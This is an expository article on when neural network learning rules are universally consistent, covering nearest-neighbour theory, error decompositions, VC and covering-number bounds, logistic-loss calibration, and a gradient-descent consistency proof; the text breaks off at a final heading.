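# Universal consistency of neural network estimators: what it requires and whether standard training achieves it

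## What does it mean for a learning rule to be universally consistent?

A learning rule is a procedure that turns a sample of examples into a predictor, a function that predicts a response for any new input. The rule is universally consistent if the error of its predictors approaches the lowest achievable error as the sample grows, whatever probability distribution produced the data. The idea comes from nonparametric statistics, which estimates functions without assuming a formula for them in advance. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that a simple rule, averaging the responses at the nearest sample points, is universally consistent. Histogram rules, kernel regression and support vector machines are too, as Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020) note in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*.

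Neural networks are a harder case because their predictors come from a training process, usually some form of gradient descent, whose result depends on the network's size, its starting weights, the step size and when training stops. Mathematicians have proved universal consistency for some versions of gradient descent and disproved it for others, using the same few definitions.

### Risk and the regression function

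Let the input X be a vector of d real numbers and the response Y a real number, with unknown joint distribution P. For example, X might hold the floor area, age and location of a house, and Y its price. Two houses with the same X can sell for different prices, so no function of X predicts Y exactly. The part of Y that X does not determine is the noise. The sample D_n = (X₁, Y₁), …, (X_n, Y_n) consists of n independent draws from P.

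The risk of a predictor f is its expected loss on a new example. Under squared loss this is

R(f) = E|f(X) − Y|².

The empirical risk is the average loss on the sample, (1/n) Σ |f(X_i) − Y_i|². We can calculate it from the sample, but calculating the risk requires knowing P. The two can differ greatly. For example, a function that passes through every training point has zero empirical risk, even if it predicts new points badly. The Bayes risk R* is the lowest risk that any function can have under P, and the excess risk of f is R(f) − R*.

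Under squared loss the best predictor has a simple form. The regression function f*(x) = E[Y | X = x] is the mean response among all examples with input x. To see that nothing beats it, add and subtract f*(X) inside the square and multiply out:

E|f(X) − Y|² = E|f(X) − f*(X)|² + E|f*(X) − Y|² + 2E[(f(X) − f*(X))(f*(X) − Y)].

The last term is zero. Hold X at some value: the factor f(X) − f*(X) is then a constant, and f*(X) − Y averages to zero because f*(X) is the mean of Y at that value. Of the two terms that remain, E|f*(X) − Y|² does not involve f at all, and the other cannot be negative and vanishes when f = f*. So f* attains the Bayes risk, the Bayes risk is the average variance of the noise, and

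R(f) − R* = E|f(X) − f*(X)|².

The excess risk is the mean squared distance between the predictor and the regression function. Györfi (2018), in *Nonparametric Estimations and Predictions*, uses this identity to justify judging an estimate by that distance. The mean is taken over inputs drawn from P, so a large error in a region where inputs almost never fall adds almost nothing to the excess risk. A predictor with small excess risk can still be inaccurate. If house prices were mostly noise, even the best possible predictor would be poor, and a consistent rule would only approach that predictor's accuracy as the sample grew.

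In classification, Y is a label and the usual loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the probability of a wrong label. The best classifier picks the most probable label for each input. Bayes risk and excess risk are defined as before, but the excess risk is no longer a squared distance.

### Consistency for one distribution and for all

The excess risk of f_n, the predictor that a rule produces from D_n, depends on the random sample, so it can go to zero in more than one sense. Györfi calls a rule weakly consistent for P if the expected excess risk tends to zero, and strongly consistent for P if the excess risk itself tends to zero with probability one. Holzmüller and Steinwart use convergence in probability, which means that for each ε > 0, the probability that the excess risk is at least ε tends to zero. Convergence in expectation implies this, because that probability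 is at most the expected excess risk divided by ε. People usually count both as weak forms of consistency. *Universal consistency and rates of convergence of multiclass prototype algorithms* (2020) has the same weak and strong definitions as Györfi for classifiers, with the probability of a mistake as the risk.

Strong consistency requires the excess risk to converge to zero with probability one along the sequence of predictors trained on a single growing sample. Suppose a rule's excess risk is 1 with probability 1/n and zero otherwise, independently at each sample size n. The rule is weakly consistent because its probability of failure goes to zero. But the sum of 1/n diverges, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma, infinitely many failures occur with probability one. Someone who kept adding data and retraining would never reach a point after which the failures stopped, so the rule is not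 strongly consistent.

A rule is universally consistent, weakly or strongly, if it is consistent for every distribution in a very broad class. For regression, the usual class contains every P with E[Y²] finite. The function f* need not be smooth or even continuous, the inputs need not have a density, and the noise need not have any particular shape.

Some condition on the size of Y is unavoidable. Tsir Cohen, Hanneke and Kontorovich (2026), in *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses*, construct a case where every rule fails even though there is no noise. Inputs are uniform on (0, 1), which is divided into the intervals (1/2, 1), (1/4, 1/2), (1/8, 1/4) and so on. On the j-th interval, of length 2⁻ʲ, the response is constant, and a fair coin decides whether it is 0 or 2²ʲ⁺¹. Once the coins are flipped, Y is a function of X, so the Bayes risk is zero. But a finite sample misses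 infinitely many intervals, and on each of those the learner can only guess. With probability at least one half, the guess adds 2ʲ or more to the expected absolute error. This happens on infinitely many intervals, so the risk is infinite for every n. The mean of |Y| is also infinite in this example, so requiring E[Y²] to be finite rules it out.

A learning rule is universally consistent in the weak sense if, for every distribution P and every ε > 0, there is an N such that the expected excess risk is below ε whenever n ≥ N. N may depend on P. No rule can meet the stronger requirement that, for each ε, the same N work for all distributions, because for any rule the excess risk goes to zero arbitrarily slowly for some distributions. The definition also doesn't guarantee good performance at any particular sample size. For example, a rule that returns the zero function for every sample of fewer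 than a billion examples, and averages over nearest neighbours for larger samples, is universally consistent.

One distribution is enough to refute universal consistency. A rule that succeeds on every data set anyone has tried is still not universally consistent if it fails in the limit on one artificial distribution. The failure theorems for neural networks all take this form, so it matters how strange the distribution in each one is.

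### Stone's theorem and nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour rule predicts the response at x by averaging the responses of the k sample points whose inputs lie closest to x. It involves no training, and the only choice is k, which must be specified for every sample size n to define the rule completely.

Stone's theorem covers any rule that predicts with a weighted average of the sample responses, where the weights depend on the inputs. Biau and Devroye (2015) use it in *Lectures on the Nearest Neighbor Method* to show that the nearest neighbour rule is universally consistent if and only if the number of neighbours grows without limit (k → ∞) while their share of the sample goes to zero (k/n → 0).

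Increasing k reduces the effect of noise. Each response in the average is the value of f* at a neighbour plus an independent error with mean zero. If those errors have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/k, which does not shrink if k is fixed. With k = 1, the prediction is the response of the closest point, and more data bring that point closer without reducing the noise in its response. Biau and Devroye prove that the excess risk of this rule tends to the noise variance for every distribution with finite E[Y²], so its risk tends to twice the Bayes risk. The same problem affects a related method that fits a Gaussian process (a probabilistic model of smooth functions) to the m nearest points. Allison, Maciazek and Stephenson (2026), in *The Theory and Practice of Highly Scalable Gaussian Process Regression*, show that with m fixed its mean squared error tends to σ²(1 + 1/m). With ten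 neighbours, that limit is 10% above the optimum. The excess disappears when m grows while m/n tends to zero.

The condition k/n → 0 keeps the average local. Let x be a point where inputs occur, meaning that every ball around x, however small, has positive probability. As n grows, the fraction of sample points inside a ball of radius ε approaches the ball's probability, while the fraction that the rule uses, k/n, goes to zero. Eventually, all k neighbours lie inside the ball. Since this holds for every ε, the neighbours close in on x. If k were always a tenth of the sample, the rule would always average over a region that holds a tenth of all inputs, and would blur any finer detail of f*. In the extreme case k = n, the neighbourhood is the entire sample and the predictor is constant, as *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) points out for classifiers.

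If f* is continuous, these two facts nearly finish the proof. The theorem also allows f* to be discontinuous everywhere, and for that case Stone needed a further condition. Any square-integrable f* is close, in mean square, to some continuous function g, but the neighbours of a typical point might repeatedly fall on the rare inputs where f* and g differ. A geometric argument rules this out. Finitely many narrow cones that share a corner at one point can cover d-dimensional space. Within each cone, that point can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most k sample points, so its total is at most k times the number of cones. This limits the influence of any one input, so a small average difference between f* and g stays small after averaging over neighbours. The number of cones depends only on the dimension d. In an infinite-dimensional space, finitely many cones do not suffice, and the rule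 can fail.

For smoother problems one can see the two conditions pulling against each other in a single formula. Györfi assumes bounded inputs in at least three dimensions, noise variance at most σ², and a regression function whose value changes by at most C times the distance moved. The expected excess risk is then at most

σ²/k + c·C²·(k/n)^(2/d),

where c does not depend on n or k. The first term falls as k rises, the second climbs, and both vanish under Stone's conditions. The constants σ and C belong to the distribution, so the sample size at which the bound drops below a given ε does too. Györfi also gives a small simulated example in one dimension, with 200 noisy points around a curve made of four polynomial pieces. Averaging over 3 neighbours gave a mean squared distance from the true curve of 0.0117, 12 neighbours gave 0.0042, and 50 gave 0.0099.

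Twelve is a good choice of k for those 200 points, but a rule that keeps k at 12 for every n is not universally consistent, because k must grow with n. Taking k near √n satisfies both conditions, and so does k near log n, the example in *Statistical Learning Theory*. Devroye, Gyorfi and colleagues (1994), in *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates*, showed that for bounded responses the same two conditions, k → ∞ and k/n → 0, also give strong consistency (almost-sure convergence), provided ties in distance are broken at random. For unbounded responses, with error measured by the mean absolute distance from f*, they proved strong consistency under the additional condition that k/log n → ∞, so this result does not cover k near log n. In the bounded case, they also showed that the probability of a large error is below a bound that shrinks exponentially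 in n. The exponent depends on the distribution only through the bound on Y, but the inequality holds only from some sample size n₀ onwards, and n₀ depends on the distribution.

One can choose k from the data, rather than by a formula, by splitting the sample, computing the predictor for many values of k on one part, and keeping the value that does best on the other. When the responses are bounded, Györfi shows that the expected excess risk is at most that of the best candidate multiplied by a factor slightly above one, plus a term proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by the size of the held-out part. With half the sample held out and every possible k as a candidate, the extra term goes to zero, and the best k does at least as well as k = √n, which is a consistent choice. The whole procedure, including the selection of k, is therefore consistent for every distribution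 with bounded responses. Choosing a network's width or stopping time on held-out data uses the same method.

### A neural network as a learning rule

The simplest neural network with any flexibility has one hidden layer. It computes

f(x; θ) = c + Σ w_i φ(a_i·x + b_i), with i running from 1 to m.

Each of the m terms is a neuron. It takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a number b_i (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation. This is usually the ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, 0), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The number of neurons m is the width, and θ stands for all (d + 2)m + 1 adjustable numbers. Without the activation, the sum would be a linear function of x. With the ReLU and a one-dimensional input, each neuron contributes a line with a single bend at −b_i/a_i, so the graph of the network consists of at most m + 1 connected straight pieces.

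Training means choosing θ. Gradient descent starts from some θ₀ and repeats the step

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∇R_n(θ_t),

where R_n(θ) is the empirical risk of the network with weights θ, the gradient ∇R_n lists how fast it changes with each weight, and η > 0 is the step size. Each step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the empirical risk fastest. Nearest-neighbour averaging has a formula for its answer, and so does linear regression. Here the empirical risk is a complicated surface over the space of weights, and gradient descent has access only to the slope where it stands. It may come to rest in a spot from which every small move leads up, although far lower ground exists elsewhere.

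The weights start at random values because neurons that began with identical weights would receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the network would behave as if it had a single neuron. In the set-up that Holzmüller and Steinwart analyse, which includes a very common initialization method, the a_i come from a symmetric distribution of fixed spread, the w_i come from one whose spread shrinks like 1/√m, and all biases start at zero. The predictor therefore depends on the random initial weights as well as on the sample, and expectations and probabilities in theorems about networks are taken over both.

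Universal consistency is therefore a property of a whole schedule rather than of a single neural network. For each sample size n, the schedule specifies a width m_n, a distribution for the starting weights, a step size η_n and a number of steps T_n. Training a network of width 512 on ten thousand examples carries out one entry of a schedule, even if the network has low error on new data. Countless schedules share that entry, and some are universally consistent while others are not, so an experiment at a single sample size cannot distinguish between them.

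A ReLU network whose width stays the same for all n cannot be universally consistent, even if training always found the best possible weights. Györfi notes that parametric estimates in general, whatever the data, come no closer to the regression function than the best function of the assumed form. For a one-dimensional network of width m, the gap can be calculated with a zigzag. Suppose the inputs are uniform on [0, 1], the interval is divided into 2(m + 1) equal parts, and the noise-free response rises linearly from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on each part. The network has at most m bends, so it is linear on at least m + 2 of the parts. By symmetry, the best linear fit on each of these is the constant 1/2, which has mean squared error 1/12. These make up more than half of the parts, so the excess risk exceeds 1/24 for every setting of the weights and every n. A network with 4m + 4 neurons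 can reproduce this zigzag exactly, but it fails in the same way on a zigzag with enough additional teeth.

The width therefore has to grow with the sample size. This removes the obstacle, much as shrinking the share k/n does for nearest neighbours, but a large enough network can also fit the noise in its sample. Gradient descent adds a difficulty that nearest neighbours don't have, because training may not find the right weights even if they exist. *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data* (2026) argues that a guarantee for gradient descent has to control approximation, generalisation and optimisation errors together, and credits Drews and Kohler (2024) with a proof of universal consistency along those lines.

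### The tangent kernel

One tool turns up in theorems on both sides of the question. It describes how a training step at one input changes the prediction at another. For a network f(x; θ), the tangent kernel is

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ), ∇f(x′; θ)⟩,

the inner product of two lists of derivatives with respect to the weights, one taken at x and one at x′. It is large when the same weights matter in the same way for both inputs. Put the gradient descent step into the network and keep only first-order terms, and the prediction at x changes by approximately

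−(2η/n) Σ K(x, X_i)(f(X_i; θ) − Y_i).

Each training point shifts the prediction at x to correct its own error, by an amount proportional to the kernel K. Researchers usually call K the neural tangent kernel, and Holzmüller and Steinwart credit the approach to Jacot and colleagues (2018).

In general K changes during training, because the gradients depend on θ, but in a very wide network it may hardly change at all. Suppose the hidden weights a_i start at an ordinary size and the output weights w_i at a size of about 1/√m. Changing each of the m output weights by about 1/m is enough to move the prediction by a fixed amount, if all the changes push it in the same direction. That change is smaller than the weights' starting size by a factor of √m, and the hidden weights need to move even less. As m grows, each weight therefore stays closer to its starting value, though the function they jointly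 compute still changes substantially. Because the weights move so little, the network is nearly equal to its first-order expansion, f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ − θ₀⟩. This expansion is still a nonlinear function of x, but it is linear in the weights, so its empirical risk is convex and every local minimum is global. Gradient descent then behaves like linear regression on a fixed collection of random features, and K at the starting weights determines the path it takes. The width required depends on the sample size, the scale of the starting weights and the length of training. In a narrower network, or one that trains for longer, the weights can move far enough to change the kernel, and the linear description is no longer accurate.

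## What must a neural network procedure get right?

A trained network can have higher risk than necessary for three reasons. The network may be too small to represent a function close to f* (approximation error), the sample may lead to a poor choice among the functions it can represent (estimation error), or training may end at weights whose empirical risk is far above the minimum (optimisation error).

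### Splitting the excess risk

Let F_n be the set of functions that the network can represent at sample size n, given its width and any limits on its weights. Let f_n be the trained network and g any other function in F_n. Adding and subtracting terms gives

R(f_n) − R* = [R(g) − R*] + [R(f_n) − R_n(f_n)] + [R_n(f_n) − R_n(g)] + [R_n(g) − R(g)].

The second and fourth brackets each compare the risk of one function in F_n with its empirical risk, so neither can exceed the largest such gap over the whole of F_n. The third bracket is at most the difference between R_n(f_n) and the lowest empirical risk in F_n. Since g was arbitrary, we can take its risk as close as we like to the lowest in F_n, which gives

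R(f_n) − R* ≤ [inf R(f) − R*] + 2 sup |R(f) − R_n(f)| + [R_n(f_n) − inf R_n(f)],

with every inf (lowest value) and sup (highest value) taken over f in F_n. The terms on the right are the approximation error, a bound on the estimation error, and the optimisation error. If f_n minimises the empirical risk exactly, the last term is zero and two components remain, as in the survey *Deep learning* (2021).

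If all three terms tend to zero for every distribution, the rule is universally consistent. Every universally consistent rule must have an approximation error that tends to zero, because f_n belongs to F_n and can't have lower risk than the best function in F_n. But a rule can be consistent while either of the other terms stays large.

### Approximation

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any measurable function to any accuracy if it has enough neurons. The activation can be any squashing function, meaning one that rises from 0 to 1 without ever decreasing. George Cybenko and Ken-ichi Funahashi independently published similar results the same year. The usual statement of this universal approximation theorem is that for every continuous function f on a closed cube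 and every ε > 0, some network differs from f by less than ε at every point of the cube.

One proof uses Fourier series. A finite sum of terms like cos(a·x) and sin(a·x) comes within ε/2 of f everywhere on the cube. Each term varies in only one direction, so it is a function of the single number a·x, and a staircase function with enough steps can approximate it closely. A neuron with a steep squashing function makes one step. Adding up the staircases for all the terms gives a network with one hidden layer.

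The theorem fails if the activation is a polynomial, because a network with an activation of degree r is itself a polynomial of degree at most r in x, however wide it is. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and three colleagues showed that polynomials are the only exception among continuous activations and many discontinuous ones. The ReLU is not a polynomial, so the theorem covers it.

Universal consistency needs more than this, because f* can be discontinuous everywhere and the inputs can be unbounded. As in the proof of Stone's theorem, we can approximate f* by a continuous function g that is zero outside some cube and satisfies E|f*(X) − g(X)|² ≤ ε. A network h with E|h(X) − g(X)|² ≤ ε then satisfies E|h(X) − f*(X)|² ≤ 4ε. But the approximation theorem guarantees that h is close to g only on a cube. A ReLU network typically grows linearly far from the origin, so its mean squared error can be infinite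 if the inputs have infinite variance.

Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, showed that networks with any bounded, nonconstant activation approximate every square-integrable function in mean square, whatever the distribution of the inputs. The result extends to ReLU networks because two ReLU neurons can form a bounded ramp, φ(z + 1) − φ(z), which equals 0 for z below −1 and 1 for z above 0. So the approximation error tends to zero for every distribution with finite E[Y²], provided that the width and any limits on the weights both grow without bound.

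### Estimation

For any single function f, the law of large numbers makes R_n(f) approach R(f). This is not enough for a trained network, because training uses the sample to choose the function and so tends to choose one whose empirical risk happens to be low. *Statistical Learning Theory* presents Vapnik and Chervonenkis's main result on this point, which is that minimising the empirical risk over a fixed class of functions leads to the best function in the class exactly when the empirical risk converges to the risk uniformly over all functions in the class.

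The sample size this requires depends on the size of the class. In classification, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a gap above ε by 2exp(−2nε²) for one classifier. For N classifiers, the bound on the probability that any of them has such a gap is N times as large, so n must be large compared with log N. A network has infinitely many weight settings, but it can produce only finitely many labellings of n given inputs, and that number can take the place of N. The VC dimension V of a class is the largest number of points that it can label in all 2^V ways. Once n exceeds V, the number of labellings grows like a power of n instead of doubling with every new point.

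For a network whose neurons use the threshold activation (0 for negative inputs, 1 for positive ones), the number of labellings is at most (en)^((d+2)m+1), where e ≈ 2.718. The exponent is the number of weights. The standard proof then bounds the probability that the empirical minimiser's risk exceeds the lowest in its class by more than ε:

8·(en)^((d+2)m+1)·exp(−nε²/128).

The logarithm of the first factor that depends on n grows like m log n, while the exponential contributes −nε²/128. The product therefore tends to zero for every ε if (m log n)/n → 0. A width of √n meets this condition and a width of n/10 doesn't:

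| Sample size n | Width √n | (m log n)/n | Width n/10 | (m log n)/n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.092 | 1,000 | 0.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 100,000 | 1.4 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0018 | 10,000,000 | 1.8 |

With ten input variables, width √n and ε = 0.1, the bound drops below 1, and so becomes informative, only at about 24 trillion examples. The actual estimation error may be small with far fewer examples, but this argument can't prove it.

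A wider network therefore has a smaller approximation error but a looser bound on its estimation error. *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (Barron, 1994) combines the two in one bound for squared loss. For a network of width m fitted to n examples in d dimensions, the mean squared distance from the target is at most C²/m + (md/n) log n, up to constant factors. C measures how much the target oscillates and is defined as the first moment of the magnitude of the target's Fourier transform. The two terms balance at a width near C·√(n/(d log n)), or about 85C for a million examples in ten dimensions. The bound gives no guarantee for the many targets with infinite C, though the approximation error still tends to zero as the width grows.

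### Consistency of global minimisers

Farago and Lugosi (1993), in *Strong universal consistency of neural network classifiers*, controlled both the approximation error and the estimation error. They studied networks with one hidden layer of m threshold neurons, trained by choosing the weights that make the fewest mistakes on n training examples. The resulting classifier is strongly universally consistent if m → ∞ and (m log n)/n → 0. The first condition makes the approximation error vanish. The second ensures that the probabilities in the bound above have a finite sum over n, so with probability one the estimation error exceeds ε only finitely often.

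Some sigmoids (S-shaped activations) give an infinite VC dimension with only two hidden neurons, even if they are increasing and infinitely differentiable. These functions contain tiny wiggles, and suitable weights can magnify them into any labelling. *Universal Consistency of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) points to a similar failure for networks with two hidden layers and a number of unrestricted weights proportional to d. If the VC dimension is infinite, no useful bound can hold for all distributions at a given sample size.

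Limiting the size of the output weights avoids this problem. Covering numbers measure the size of a class at a chosen resolution. The covering number at scale ε is the smallest number of functions such that every network in the class is within ε of at least one of them, on average over the sample inputs. Wiggles much smaller than ε don't affect this number, and the limit on the output weights restricts how much the network can magnify them.

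Halbert White used limits of this kind in 1990 to prove consistency for squared loss, letting the width and the permitted weights grow slowly with n. Gábor Lugosi and Kenneth Zeger removed the limits on the hidden weights in 1995. For classification with labels 0 and 1, they considered the network that minimises the average absolute error |f(X_i) − Y_i| subject to |c| + Σ|w_i| ≤ B_n, and predicted the label 1 when its output exceeds 1/2. With any sigmoid activation, this classifier is universally consistent if

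m_n → ∞, B_n → ∞ and m_n·B_n²·log(m_n·B_n)/n → 0.

The factor m·log(mB) comes from the logarithm of the covering number. The factor B² appears because larger output weights allow larger losses, and averages of larger losses need more samples to converge.

With squared loss, the losses can be as large as a multiple of B_n². The 2002 textbook on nonparametric regression by László Györfi and three co-authors gives the corresponding condition as m_n·B_n⁴·log(m_n·B_n²)/n → 0, with m_n and B_n tending to infinity. For squashing activations, the minimiser is then weakly universally consistent over all distributions with finite E[Y²]. It is strongly so if B_n⁴/n^(1−δ) → 0 also holds for some δ > 0. Width √n with B_n = n^(1/10) satisfies all these conditions. Width √n with B_n = n^(1/8) satisfies Lugosi and Zeger's condition for absolute error but not the one for squared loss, because m_n·B_n⁴ equals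 n.

When Y is unbounded, a few very large values can prevent uniform convergence, so the proof also truncates Y at ±T. Because E[Y²] is finite, truncation changes Y only slightly in mean square when T is large. Similar results exist for deeper architectures. *Universal Consistency of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* proves strong universal consistency for empirical risk minimisation over a class of convolutional networks, without attaching different fully connected layers for different tasks.

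### Why the logistic loss works for classification

Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of classification errors, because a small change in the weights usually leaves every predicted label unchanged. Practitioners instead minimise a smooth substitute, most often the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−Y·f(X))), where Y = ±1 is the true label and the sign of f(X) is the predicted label.

To see that the substitute has the right target, fix an input x, let η be the probability that Y = 1 there, and let t = f(x). The expected loss is

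η·log(1 + e^(−t)) + (1 − η)·log(1 + e^t),

which is lowest at t = log(η/(1 − η)). This is positive when η > 1/2 and negative when η < 1/2, so the best function for the logistic loss has the same sign as the best classifier.

Now suppose that f has the wrong sign at x. The expected loss is convex in t and its minimum is on the other side of zero, so its value at f(x) is at least its value at zero, log 2. The minimum equals the entropy H(η) = −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η), and log 2 − H(η) is at least (2η − 1)²/2 by Pinsker's inequality. Choosing the wrong label at x raises the probability of a mistake by |2η − 1|. The square of that increase is therefore at most twice the excess logistic loss at x. Averaging over inputs, and using the fact that the square of a mean is at most the mean of the squares, gives

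excess classification risk ≤ √(2 × excess logistic risk).

Tong Zhang proved inequalities of this kind in 2004 for a range of losses. In 2006 Peter Bartlett, Michael Jordan and Jon McAuliffe proved that, for a convex loss that depends on the product Y·f(X), driving the excess risk to zero also drives the excess classification risk to zero if and only if the loss has a negative slope at zero. The square root makes the guarantee weak. An excess logistic risk of 0.005 guarantees an excess classification risk of at most ten percentage points, and lowering that bound to one point requires an excess logistic risk of 0.00005.

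The excess logistic risk here is relative to the best of all functions, not the best network in F_n. If F_n is too small, its network with the lowest logistic risk may classify worse than another network in F_n. At inputs where the label is certain, the ideal output is infinite, so limits on the weights have to loosen as n grows. Squared loss also works for classification. If the labels are 0 and 1 and the classifier predicts 1 when f(X) ≥ 1/2, its excess classification risk is at most 2√(excess squared risk), so any universally consistent regression rule yields a universally consistent classifier.

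### Very wide and very deep classifiers

The classical theorems require far fewer neurons than training examples, but many modern networks have more weights than examples. Ko and Huo (2024), in *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, state a theorem for larger networks. They assume that the inputs lie in a cube and that the network's width or depth is at least n, the number of training examples. They also assume that the number of nonzero weights is at most a constant times n, and that the weights have a size limit that grows with n. They conclude that the network with the lowest average logistic loss in this class is strongly universally consistent.

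The theorem defines its predictor as the global minimiser, so it assumes that this network has been found. Ko and Huo write that they do not consider how to obtain the classifier, but they still call it computationally feasible because the logistic loss is convex. The loss is convex in the network's output, but the output is not linear in the weights, so the empirical risk is generally not convex in the weights.

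The proof has a more serious problem. Ko and Huo first show that some network in the class has a loss of at most (log 2)/n on every training example. The minimiser's average loss is therefore also at most (log 2)/n, so its loss on any one example is at most log 2, which they take to mean that it labels every training point correctly. The rest of the argument uses only this property of the minimiser, so if it were valid, it would prove that every sequence of ReLU networks with no training mistakes is consistent.

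Ko and Huo's proof relies on the false claim that every network with high risk eventually does worse on the sample than a nearly optimal one. When the inputs have a density, then for any sample, a large enough network can use narrow spikes to label all n training points correctly and still give the worse label almost everywhere else. *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime* (2019) shows that for squared loss, too, some large networks with zero training error are consistent and others fail badly. Ko and Huo's conclusion might still hold for the particular minimisers they define, since minimising the logistic loss under a weight limit favours some fits over others, but a proof would have to use that property.

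If the labels contain no noise, large width is much easier to handle. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, study networks with one hidden layer and all weights between −1 and 1, on data whose two classes lie a positive distance apart. Suppose that a network of width m₀ classifies the distribution perfectly, with outputs at least γ away from zero. For ReLU networks wider than m₀, every minimiser of the empirical logistic risk has an error probability of at most a constant times

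m₀/(γm) + d(m₀ + γ)·√(log 4d)/(γ√n) + √(log(2/δ)/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The width m appears only in a denominator, so networks far wider than the sample do no harm. Universal consistency is out of reach of this argument because it excludes noisy labels. But the result does extend to approximate minimisers. If training gets within a factor q of the lowest empirical risk, only the first term changes, to q·m₀/(γm), and a network q times as wide makes up for the imperfect training.

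### Finding a minimiser

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a tiny network exactly can be intractable. Their network has two hidden threshold neurons and one output neuron, and the problem is to decide whether any weights make it label a given training set correctly. This problem is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the number of inputs and examples. The result concerns the worst possible training sets, but samples from a particular distribution may be easier.

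Farago and Lugosi showed that exact training takes polynomial time in n if the width and the input dimension stay fixed. But universal consistency requires the width to grow, and their method's running time is exponential in width times dimension. Even a single threshold neuron can divide ten thousand points in ten dimensions in about 5 × 10³³ ways.

Minimising squared loss becomes easy in a sufficiently wide network. If the training inputs are distinct, one can leave the hidden weights and biases at random values and solve n linear equations for output weights that fit every response exactly. But the classical consistency theorems require (m log n)/n to tend to zero, which it no longer does at such widths, and a perfect fit alone does not guarantee consistency. The theorems apply to narrower networks, where minimisers are hard to find.

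Consistency doesn't require an exact minimiser. In the inequality at the start of this section, the optimisation error only has to tend to zero, at any speed, and some network rules are consistent even though their optimisation error doesn't. A histogram rule divides the input space into cubes of side s_n and predicts the mean response in each cube. For bounded data, *Empirical Risk Minimization in the Interpolating Regime* proves such rules universally consistent when s_n → 0 and log n/(n·s_nᵈ) → 0, even if the partition depends on the sample in a limited way. A threshold network with two hidden layers can reproduce a histogram on a fixed grid. The first layer tests which side of each grid plane the input lies on, the second identifies the cube, and the output weights are the cube means. All the weights come from simple formulas. Other weights in the same architecture would usually fit the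 sample better, by moving the planes to fit the noise, so the optimisation error need not vanish.

Gradient descent follows no such formula, so proving its consistency requires analyzing the training itself. *On the universal consistency of an over-parametrized deep neural network estimate* (Drews and Kohler, 2024) gives such a proof for a network made of many smaller networks computed in parallel.

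## Can gradient descent reach the best classifier for every distribution?

Gradient descent can reach the best classifier for every distribution with bounded inputs. Ji, Li and Telgarsky proved in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (2021) that ordinary gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer is strongly universally consistent for classification, if the width, the number of steps and the scale of the output follow a certain schedule. Farago and Lugosi's 1993 theorem required the weights with the fewest training mistakes, which nobody knows how to find efficiently. Gradient descent is a simple way to find weights, but the schedule requires enormously wide networks.

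### The network and its training

Each label Y is 1 or −1, and p(x) is the probability that Y = 1 at input x. The theorem allows any measurable p, so the labels can be noisy everywhere, and the amount of noise can vary with x in any way. The inputs must have length at most 1, which rescaling achieves for any bounded inputs. If the inputs are unbounded, first taking the arctangent of each coordinate makes them bounded without changing the Bayes risk.

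The network computes

f(x) = (ρ/√m) Σ s_j φ(a_j·x), with j running from 1 to m,

where φ is the ReLU and ρ > 0 scales the output. The output signs s_j are random and stay fixed. The hidden weights a_j start as independent standard Gaussian vectors, and gradient descent adjusts only these. There are no biases, but appending a constant to every input has the same effect.

Training lowers the average logistic loss, which is minimized by a function with the same sign as the best classifier. Every step uses the whole sample and the same step size, 4/ρ². After t steps, the rule returns the weights with the lowest empirical risk along the path.

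### A good network near the starting weights

The empirical risk is not convex in the hidden weights, so it is hard to predict where gradient descent will go. The proof shows that a good set of weights exists close to the initial weights and that gradient descent does almost as well.

The good weights come from an infinitely wide reference model,

f_U(x) = E[U(v)·x · 1{v·x ≥ 0}],

where v is a standard Gaussian vector, 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and U assigns a vector to every v. Here v determines which inputs switch a neuron on, and U(v) determines what the neuron contributes when it is on.

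For every p and every ε > 0, there is a bounded U whose logistic risk is within ε of the Bayes risk. The ideal output, log(p(x)/(1 − p(x))), may be infinite or discontinuous, so the proof approximates it in three steps. Let τ be the smaller of ε/4 and 1/2.

- Clipping p to the range from τ to 1 − τ makes the ideal output finite and raises the risk by at most 2τ.
- Lusin's theorem gives a continuous function that equals the clipped output except on a set of inputs with very small probability. This adds at most τ.
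- A universal approximation theorem for infinitely wide networks gives a U whose output is within τ of the continuous function at every input. This also adds at most τ.

Let M be the larger of 4 and the length of the longest vector U(v). Distributions that are harder to approximate need a larger M.

A network of width m can imitate the reference model by moving each hidden weight vector from its starting value a_j to

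z_j = a_j + s_j U(a_j)/(ρ√m).

If no neuron switched on or off during this move, the output at x would change by (1/m) Σ U(a_j)·x · 1{a_j·x ≥ 0}. This is an average of m independent draws with expectation f_U(x), so it approaches f_U(x) as m grows. Each of the m neurons moves by at most M/(ρ√m), so the distance from the starting weights A₀ to the copy Z (the square root of the sum of squared changes) is at most M/ρ.

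The starting network's output remains as a random error of size about ρ. Where p(x) = 1/2, for example, the ideal output is zero, but the starting network returns a nonzero value. A smaller ρ reduces this error, but the weights then have to move further to change the output by a given amount, and more neurons switch on or off as they do. Setting ρ = m^(−1/8) balances the two effects. Ji and colleagues call the scaling a brute-force method and leave open whether it is useful in practice.

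### Why gradient descent does almost as well

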